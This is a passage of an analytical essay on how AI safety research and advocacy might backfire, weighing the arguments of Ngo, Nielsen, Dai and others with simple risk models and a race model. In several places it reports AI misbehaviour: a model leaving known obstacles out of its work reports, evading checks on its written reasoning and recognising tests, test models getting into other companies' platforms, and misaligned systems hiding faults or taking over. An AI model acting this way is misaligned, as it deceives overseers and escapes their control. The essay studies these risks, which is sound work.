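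These figures, which describe models from 2024 and earlier, mainly show that capability raises many safety scores by itself. They don't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, because they compare different models, and most of the differences come from size and training. A researcher might improve one model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, and the correlation would not reveal this. But a researcher who sets out to raise one of these safety scores may drift into capabilities research, and a funder who sees only the score cannot tell whether this has happened.

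Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last, because early work on the robustness of image recognition controlled for capability but later work stopped doing so. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had meant that part only as a comparison.

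A high correlation also suggests that a fault will disappear in the next generation of models without help from safety researchers. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as the models became more capable, so they need separate work. The study did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

### When safety researchers change teams

Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, later moved to DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders thought intelligence required experience of a physical or simulated world, and had paid little attention to language models. Ngo, drawing partly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, credits Irving with changing their minds. In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF,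 which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models.

Irving's expertise was clearly valuable to DeepMind, but it is much harder to estimate how many months he saved the company, because DeepMind would probably have noticed GPT-3 when OpenAI published it in 2020. Irving later left for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but they made him uneasy.

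Safety researchers can also end up working on a product without changing employer. In 2021 several people at OpenAI who were motivated by alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who later led the ChatGPT team, arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Another researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

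These individual cases don't show how many people safety programmes supply to capabilities teams. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety. Some of them might have worked on capabilities anyway, for Anthropic or a competitor.

### The case that alignment research as a whole speeds up AI

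In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He argues that AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He also compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build nuclear bombs that exploded at random, so the controls are part of what makes the weapon possible.

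Nielsen thinks most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, but he did not tell researchers to stop. He said he was torn, because people may have no chance of building safe systems without such work, yet doing it may only hasten a disaster.

By 2025 Nielsen was more critical. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, is the power it would give to whoever used it, even if it never escaped human control. It might, for example, help a cult design a deadly virus. Responsible companies could train their models to refuse, but other people could remove those safeguards or build models without them. Companies pay for alignment because customers want well-behaved products, but the market provides much less funding for better governance or defences against new weapons. Nielsen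 advises people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

If Nielsen is right about the main danger, alignment research could backfire even if it worked perfectly. Someone more worried about AI systems escaping human control would judge the same research much more favorably, and Nielsen accepts that it reduces that risk, at least in the short term.

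Ngo similarly argues, from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. At all three companies, people who called themselves alignment researchers first helped build larger language models and then added RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant so that researchers would have something to align.

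Each step had a safety justification. Researchers said they needed capable models to study, or that language models were a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. Others said that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo thinks this last argument proves too much, because people used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. If safety advocates find reasons to speed up every input to AI progress, none will be left to limit it.

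Ngo does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he says he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is more confident that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend. His history is therefore good evidence that safety researchers advanced capabilities, but not that their work backfired overall.

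Marks agrees that much alignment research has made AI more valuable. He considers this unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he also gives alignment research some credit for the fact that today's models mostly don't cause havoc and write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor. He argues that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, so alignment is a secondary cause of commercial growth.

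Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck. Marks concedes that the argument about avoiding sudden jumps looks weak in hindsight.

### Weeks gained and weeks lost

Research that advances capabilities can still be worth doing if it advances safety more. The underlying idea is to speed up technologies that make people safer and hold back dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces this idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

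Suppose a result adds as much safety progress as the whole field makes in *a* weeks at its present rate, and also makes dangerous AI arrive *c* weeks sooner. If each lost week would have brought *v* times as much safety progress as a week today, the net gain is:

net gain = a − vc

The result is good for safety only if *a* is greater than *vc*. Suppose a result adds three weeks of safety progress and takes away one week of time. If progress is steady, *v* is 1 and the net gain is two weeks. If the result takes away four weeks instead, the net loss is one week.

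Christiano thinks late weeks are worth more than today's because researchers can then study near-dangerous systems. If a late week is worth five of today's weeks, a result that gains three of today's weeks but loses one late week has a net gain of 3 − 5 = −2 of today's weeks. To break even, it could lose no more than 0.6 of a late week, or about four days.

The harm from speeding up capabilities therefore depends on which weeks researchers lose. If a result gives developers better models a week early and every later step also happens a week early, researchers lose a week of working with weaker models but have just as long to study the near-dangerous ones. If the result instead shortens the final stage, they lose a week with the near-dangerous models, when research time is most valuable. This helps to defend early work such as RLHF, but it counts against similar work done near the end.

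Another common defence is that safety researchers are a small part of the AI field. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and that each group's progress is proportional to its size. In a year, one safety researcher adds 52/500, or about 0.1, weeks of safety progress. If that work also advances capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher's year of work, it brings dangerous AI closer by 52/20,000, or 0.0026, weeks. The gain is 40 times the loss, so the work would still be good for safety unless a week lost before dangerous AI arrives was worth more than 40 weeks of safety progress today.

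This is a strong defence of the average safety researcher, but people such as Irving and Christiano were not average. If we take Christiano's guess at how much he sped up AI as 0.3%, it is 60 times one researcher's share of a field of 20,000. However, the field was smaller at the time, and his contribution to safety may also have been far above average.

The formula also leaves out anyone who isn't a safety researcher. Governments and people building defences against misuse lose the same weeks of preparation. If a week of their preparation is worth as much as a week of safety research, each lost week does twice as much harm. Nielsen would give this preparation even more weight.

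Finally, *a* includes only progress that would not have happened anyway. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that companies will eventually fix any fault that hurts their business. On this view, fixing it early gives the world no extra time to use the solution before dangerous AI arrives, because dangerous AI comes sooner too. Another commenter replied that a fault may be obvious enough for a company to start fixing it, but not obvious enough for the world to hold back AI until the fix is ready. In that case, starting early could still be valuable.

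### Using AI to do alignment research

Safety and capabilities research are hardest to separate when AI systems do the research. According to Ngo, Anthropic has pushed hard to automate alignment research over the past year. Marks describes a plan in which each generation of AI must not take over and must help researchers make the next generation meet the same two conditions. To help, it must be capable enough to do the work and must not sabotage it.

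Ngo thinks making a model better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that if companies had tried to make models better at alignment research a few years earlier, they would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The test needs a different form for a tool that changes the speed of research. Suppose automated researchers make safety research *x* times as fast and capabilities research *y* times as fast. Dangerous AI then arrives in 1/*y* of the time, and the total safety progress by that date is *x*/*y* of what it would have been without them. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the total is unchanged, but governments have half as long to prepare. If safety research goes 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast, the total falls by a quarter.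 If those speeds are swapped, it rises by a third.

Marks thinks AI currently helps much less with tasks that are hard to check, such as investigating how a model behaves, than with tasks a computer can check. If safety research involves more hard-to-check tasks than capabilities research does, *y* will tend to exceed *x*. Research that makes AI better at these tasks could then help safety catch up. But if grading them is the next bottleneck for capabilities, as Ngo suspects, the same research will also increase *y*. Neither Marks nor Ngo gives a measurement of *x* or *y*.

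Marks's experience suggests that safety and capabilities research are already hard to separate inside a company. He publishes less of his safety research than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable. To publish that work, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors.

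## When successful safety research leads to earlier or less careful deployment

Safety research can raise risk even if it makes no AI system more capable. If a known fault is keeping a model off the market, fixing it brings the release forward, and the model may still be dangerous in ways nobody has noticed.

### Problems that developers can see and problems they cannot

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that they will allow deployment without a solution. He argues that solving a legible problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes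 that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative expected value, much like capabilities research.

For most AI companies, a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a visible problem. Dai at first gave no examples of unseen problems, expecting that most readers would fail to understand them or dismiss them. One commenter suggested the gradual loss of human power to AI systems that all work as intended. Another replied that some groups find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once AI systems are under control.

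Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving an unseen problem. The chance that they have solved it after *t* years is 1 − 0.9^t. If somebody fixes the last visible problem after four years instead of five, and developers deploy at once, the chance that the unseen problem is solved before deployment falls from 41% to 34%.

Dai thinks the best response is to make unseen problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them, because leaders would then wait. But he thinks a researcher who succeeds at this should consider moving on from that problem, because solving it once it is holding up deployment brings deployment closer while other problems may still be unseen. He similarly thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, relies too heavily on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. An apparent breakthrough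 in alignment would then destroy its public case for delay while other dangers remained.

### Whether deployment really waits

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

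If they are right, fixing visible problems is valuable. Suppose an unsolved visible problem has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe after deployment, and an unsolved unseen problem has a 50% chance. Suppose also that extra research lets developers fix the visible problem in year four instead of year five.

| What developers do | Risk if the fix comes in year 5 | Risk if the fix comes in year 4 |
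|---|---|---|
| Deploy only after the fix | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Deploy in year 4 regardless | 46.2% | 32.8% |

The research adds 3.3 percentage points of risk if developers would otherwise wait, and removes 13.4 if they wouldn't, so it backfires only if the chance that they would wait is above about 80%. If the visible problem has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that threshold falls to about 51%. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for faults that are embarrassing enough to block a release but unlikely to cause a disaster.

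Some releases in 2026 were delayed. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Better safeguards led to an earlier release, as Dai's argument predicts.

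OpenAI's rules also make some progress depend on solving visible safety problems, and one solution can clear the way for more than one model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for a halt to development when a model reaches the highest level of cyber capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI built protections for its first model at that level, GPT-6 Astra, and kept them for the cheaper Terra, which it released to paying ChatGPT subscribers on several plans.

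But OpenAI has also released models with faults it knew about. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

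Dai had allowed for such cases, telling a sceptical commenter that the argument would still hold if "legible" were replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". This change makes the argument more accurate but narrower, because someone must judge each problem separately. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of a poor specification of how it should behave. If so, improving the specification reduces risk without bringing deployment forward. The delays in 2026 were also short. If researchers have a 10% chance per year of solving an unseen problem, two extra months give them only a 1.7% chance of solving it.

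Other replies concerned the division between visible and unseen problems. Visibility comes in degrees, and working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to help others understand it. Failed research on a visible problem can also strengthen the case for caution, as when attackers keep defeating every new defence against misuse. Problems often become visible because researchers can now reproduce them in experiments, and they become easier to solve at the same time. Dai himself notes that Christiano's defence of RLHF as a step towards harder alignment work would apply here too.

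### Cautious and reckless developers

Dai's argument treats developers as if they all respond alike. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, is about the differences between them. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The essay has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
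2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones, because they hold themselves to higher safety standards.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend than reckless companies will.

If all four are true, each new safeguard slows the cautious companies and helps the reckless ones take the lead. Investment and AI-assisted research then widen the gap. The author describes the present as strong research with weak policy, and thinks this is worse than having both weak, because cautious companies would then stay close enough to regain the lead through luck or a breakthrough. The best case is strong research with rules that make every company adopt the results.

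A safeguard can raise the total risk of catastrophe if it makes a cautious company less likely to build the first dangerous system. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to be first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the cautious company is first and 20% if the reckless one is. The total risk is 12.5%. A new safeguard cuts the cautious company's risk to 3%, but also cuts its chance of being first to 40%. The total risk rises to 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.2%. It would have fallen if the cautious company's chance of being first had stayed above about 44%.

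The first premise is plausible if AI systems come to do most AI research, since better systems would then build better successors. It has less support so far. The author admits that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety, so a small lead has not yet grown into a large one.

The essay calls the claim that caution slows a company down "perhaps the weakest" of the four. Safety tests use computing power, failed tests cause delays, and a cautious company may turn down profitable work. The essay cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and barred federal contractors from using its products.

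Safeguards can also annoy customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it warned that users might encounter false positives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes an angry reaction to another restriction, which made the model worse at machine learning research without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the restriction so that the model openly refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model.

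Despite this, Anthropic seems to have stayed near the front. In November 2026 Bloomberg described it and OpenAI as the two leading AI startups, with Anthropic days away from a stock market listing. OpenAI sold Terra at half the price of its predecessor while keeping Astra's protections. These cases don't show how much faster either company would have grown with fewer safeguards, but they suggest that safeguards have so far been a smaller commercial disadvantage than the argument requires.

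Unsafe products can be expensive too. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith accepts that investors and business customers may prefer safer companies, and that a reckless company may lose time recovering from a disaster. But a customer who worries about leaked data may not care about human extinction, and a sufficiently advanced misaligned system may hide its faults until it is too late for a setback to help.

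A company's caution may depend on its position in the race as well as its character. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players in a game are a weak guide to how companies behave, but the result suggests that a safeguard that slows development could also backfire by leaving a cautious company so far behind that it stops being cautious.

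Whether companies adopt safeguards unevenly depends on how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who divide their resources between safety and performance. When safety reduces performance only a little, developers stay safe even if their rivals are close behind. When it reduces performance a lot, which they think is more likely, close competitors skimp on safety. RLHF spread through the industry because it made products better, so no regulator had to impose it. The essay's argument therefore applies mainly to safeguards that substantially reduce performance. Research that shrinks this loss may get reckless companies to adopt a safeguard, and even partial adoption matters. In the example above, if the reckless company's risk also fell, from 20% to 18%, the total would be 12%, slightly below where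 it started.

The author proposes more money for lobbying and policy work, preferably without cutting research. Enforced rules would remove the cautious companies' disadvantage only against competitors that the rules also cover, since rules can push development to places they don't reach.

### How better safety can invite more risk

A company that adopts a safeguard may use it to take more risk, as a driver wearing a seatbelt may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how this could happen in AI, using a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety for performance. Suppose a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. A company that keeps its performance the same cuts its risk from 10% to 5%. But if it can now beat a competitor by building a more powerful system, it may increase performance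 until the risk is back at 10%.

In the model, this response can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement. It can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. Small improvements help most when companies already care so little about safety that they have pushed performance as far as they can. These companies cannot take more risk in exchange, so the entire improvement goes to safety. This is somewhat reassuring about reckless developers, provided that they adopt the improvement.

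A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gives different answers for different kinds of safety progress. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading system is above the threshold. In the simplest version, the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant, *h*. If *p* is the yearly growth in each company's profits when both race, keeping pace with the threshold is worth at least as much to them as racing forever when:

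h ≥ (1 − g)p

If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research progresses at half its top speed, restraint is worthwhile when *h* is at least 5% a year. If safety research speeds up to 80% of its top speed, that threshold falls to 2%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint more attractive, because the companies give up less by waiting for it.

A technique that makes disasters less likely without raising the threshold has the opposite effect. If it cuts *h* from 6% to 3% while safety still progresses at half the top speed, racing becomes more profitable than restraint. Companies that had kept to the threshold, with no risk, might then race and accept a 3% yearly risk. In the model, this backfire occurs only if companies were already holding back. If they were racing anyway, halving *h* only helps.

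### False assurance

A partial safety method can do more harm if people mistake it for a complete one. The EA Forum essay *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that if making AI safe is very hard, a system that developers believe to be safe is probably unsafe.

Suppose only 10 of every 100 advanced systems are safe. A test passes all 10 and catches 80% of the 90 unsafe ones, so 18 of the 28 systems that pass, or 64%, are unsafe. Whether the test has backfired depends on what developers would have done without it. It has cut unsafe releases from 90 to 18 if they would have released everything, but it has caused all 18 if they would have released nothing. If they would have released one system in five at random, the number of unsafe releases is the same with or without the test.

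Carlsmith thinks the worrying systems are those that behave well enough to look attractive to deploy, since nobody will want an obviously unreliable one. Safety training that removes only the obvious faults could produce more such systems. One of Dai's commenters argued that work on visible problems often makes unseen ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Christiano denies that RLHF hides problems.

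Tests are less reassuring if models can recognise them. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most alignment scores stayed about the same. Mowshowitz infers that the situation is getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone aren't enough to determine whether he is right. A developer who treats them as proof of safety is assuming that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

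A partial method might do harm even if nobody overestimates it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk will help her climb higher, which makes the fall worse. Similarly, a safety measure that postpones the first serious failure lets AI become more powerful before it fails. If the harm from a failure doubles every year, a measure that delays the failure by two years makes the harm four times as great. The measure must then have at least a 75% chance of preventing the failure altogether to make up for the added harm.

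Failure may not be certain, though Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Developers might also be able to limit the damage or learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues count only events that kill at least 10,000 people as failures, so many smaller incidents could serve as warnings. For example, after test versions of its models got into other companies' online platforms, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then cut off their internet access before resuming. Buying time is useful if developers keep learning from small failures like these, but Cappelen and colleagues' argument is much stronger if the first failure anyone notices is a catastrophe.

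Companies can also use safety research as public relations. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past technological disasters, likewise warns against mistaking better performance for better safety.

The company that benefits from releasing a model is often also the one assuring the public that it is safe. Anthropic described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release" in the press release for the product they protected. The company's interest in the release is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't mean the claim was false. Companies' safety reports can also include unfavorable results. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 disclosed several, and Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic, gave the company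 credit for this.

### Alignment as an aid to seizing power

As Nielsen warned, even perfect alignment can put dangerous power in the hands of whoever gives the orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while aligned AGI could let a small group of people do the same. A would-be dictator who cannot control an AI system cannot rely on it to carry out a long plan, and alignment research removes that obstacle. Dictators have also always needed soldiers and officials who were willing to obey, and alignment research could remove that need too.

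Let *a* be the probability that the first AGI is aligned with whoever controls it, *m* the chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned, and *u* the chance that its controllers cause a catastrophe if it is aligned. The total risk is:

risk = (1 − a)m + au

Suppose uncontrolled AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and controlled AGI has a 10% chance of leading to one through misuse. Research that raises the chance of controlling AGI from 50% to 70% then cuts the total risk from 30% to 22%. If the risk from misuse is 60% instead, the same research raises the total from 55% to 57%. In this model, alignment research backfires only if controlled AGI is more dangerous than uncontrolled AGI. The comparison also depends on which outcomes count as equally bad, so someone who thinks a dictatorship would be less terrible than extinction should give misuse less weight.

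Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is avoidable. An AI system aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would not help one group oppress the rest. A system that adopted its controllers' goals once, and did not follow later changes in them, would also be harder to use for a long campaign. But partial alignment could leave both dangers in place, making a system reliable enough to carry out one catastrophic order without preventing an AI takeover.

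They think many current methods increase the risk of misuse. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone with bad intentions. Users keep finding ways around a model's refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. People who run the company or have stolen the model are best placed to do this, because they can retrain it or alter its internal workings directly. A safeguard that stops ordinary customers may therefore do nothing to stop the people most able to seize power.

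The same difficulty affects a popular safety goal, an AI system that always lets people correct it. One of Dai's commenters asked who would decide when and how to correct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour methods that make systems harder to manipulate, and "AI control", which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. They also consider good governance essential, because someone has to operate the controls.

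## Raising attention to AI and fuelling races

Governance advocacy can do harm before it changes any rules, because a warning that AI could outthink humanity or decide wars also implies that AI would be enormously valuable to own. An investor may take the warning as a reason to invest, and a government may take it as a reason to build AI before its rivals do. Some listeners believe that AI will be powerful but ignore the danger, while others believe in the danger and conclude that they should build the first powerful system themselves.

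Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that raising attention to AI has already fuelled a race once, with technology founders, and is about to do so again with governments. He is an industry analyst who sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He recalls asking two leaders of the AI safety movement in 2013 why raising awareness would help, given that it might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk.

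### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He first mentioned the company in public at the Singularity Summit, an event connected with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the company, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute. At a party at Thiel's house he talked about why bishops and knights make chess interesting, and Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, puts Thiel's eventual investment at about $2.25 million.

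Landau-Taylor also describes Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, as a critical early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn played this down in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The safety movement therefore gave DeepMind some of its first funding and a place to meet an investor. Hassabis already had the company and the ambition, and his lecture was about what AI researchers could learn from the brain. He might have found another investor, but he probably didn't have many options, since he spent a year arranging one conversation with this one.

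Concern about AI contributed more directly to the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and if it was "going to happen anyway", he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In the same email, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprints in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid like startup employees. A month later Musk replied "Agree on all" to a fuller plan, which the newsletter reprints in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger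 humanity.

Both men knew the arguments about risk. According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, they had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Landau-Taylor adds that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, had signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference some months earlier. This shows how a person can accept a warning about AI and respond by starting a competitor. It doesn't prove that they would have stayed out of AI if they hadn't known these arguments, and Altman's email is as much about Google as about danger.

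Safety donors later helped fund OpenAI. Landau-Taylor reports that Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to it in 2017. OpenAI (2024) said its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. If the total was about $135 million and included the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied a little over a fifth of it.

Altman assumed that AI was coming whatever he did. If he was right, OpenAI changed only when AI came and who built it. But it may have changed the timing substantially, since DeepMind had paid little attention to language models before 2020.

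Anthropic's founders were already building large models at OpenAI when they left in 2021, so they didn't need a warning about AI to bring them into the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that he joined AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him it would speed up medical research. He was working on its risks by 2016. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, says the company was meant to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who cared about them. When a recruit accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

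Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks AI is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to pursue it too, and that a company could set an example from second place.

Without Anthropic, its founders might have continued similar work at OpenAI, and some of its investors would have backed other laboratories. Its effect on the speed of AI progress is therefore smaller than its size suggests. But OpenAI would also have had one fewer strong competitor without it. Anthropic's early money came partly from people close to the safety movement. Landau-Taylor points to $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was the second-largest donor to effective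 altruism.

### Whether warnings or products drew attention to AI

A simpler explanation for the boom is that AI started to work. Investors and the public noticed useful products, and most of the famous warnings came afterwards.

The dates support much of this. Google paid £400 million for DeepMind on 27 January 2014, according to *Google DeepMind*, a profile of the company. That was months before Bostrom's book came out and a year before the open letter that Musk and Sutskever signed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI followed in January 2023. The best-known call for a pause came that March and the public statement on extinction risk in May, so neither could have caused the investment that preceded them.

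Landau-Taylor grants part of the point. In 2013 he and others had imagined safety researchers racing a credible foreign project, as in the space race. The race that followed was between American companies seeking profit, which could see that ChatGPT was popular without a philosopher pointing it out.

This explanation works less well for the years before 2016. DeepMind had no product when it needed its first investors, and OpenAI existed partly because its founders had worried about AI. A few million dollars or one persuasive book could matter then in a way they cannot now. AI products already attract so much attention that a new public warning adds little, and most people who hear it could not start a laboratory. Heads of government are an exception, because they can still enter the race or speed it up.

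### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to explain why more competitors can mean more danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

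A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

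se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and the risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

When *μ* = 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in ability. In that case, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. Adding a third team lowers each team's safety level to 1/3 and raises the risk to 67%. If enmity among the three teams then falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 2/3 and the risk falls to 33%.

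Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams gamble to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a close race is dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
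|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

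Nobody knows the real value of *μ*, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has only one winner and one moment of choice, and its teams cannot make an agreement, check whether others keep it, or learn from a small accident.

### What advocacy changes in the model

A warning can change the number of teams, as it did when Altman decided that Google should have a competitor. Its effect on enmity is less obvious. Let W be the value a team puts on winning, L the value it puts on a rival's winning and D the value it puts on a disaster. Rescaling these to fit the model gives:

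e = (W − L)/(W − D)

Most warnings make the prize look bigger, which raises W and therefore enmity, but they also make disaster look worse, which lowers D and reduces enmity.

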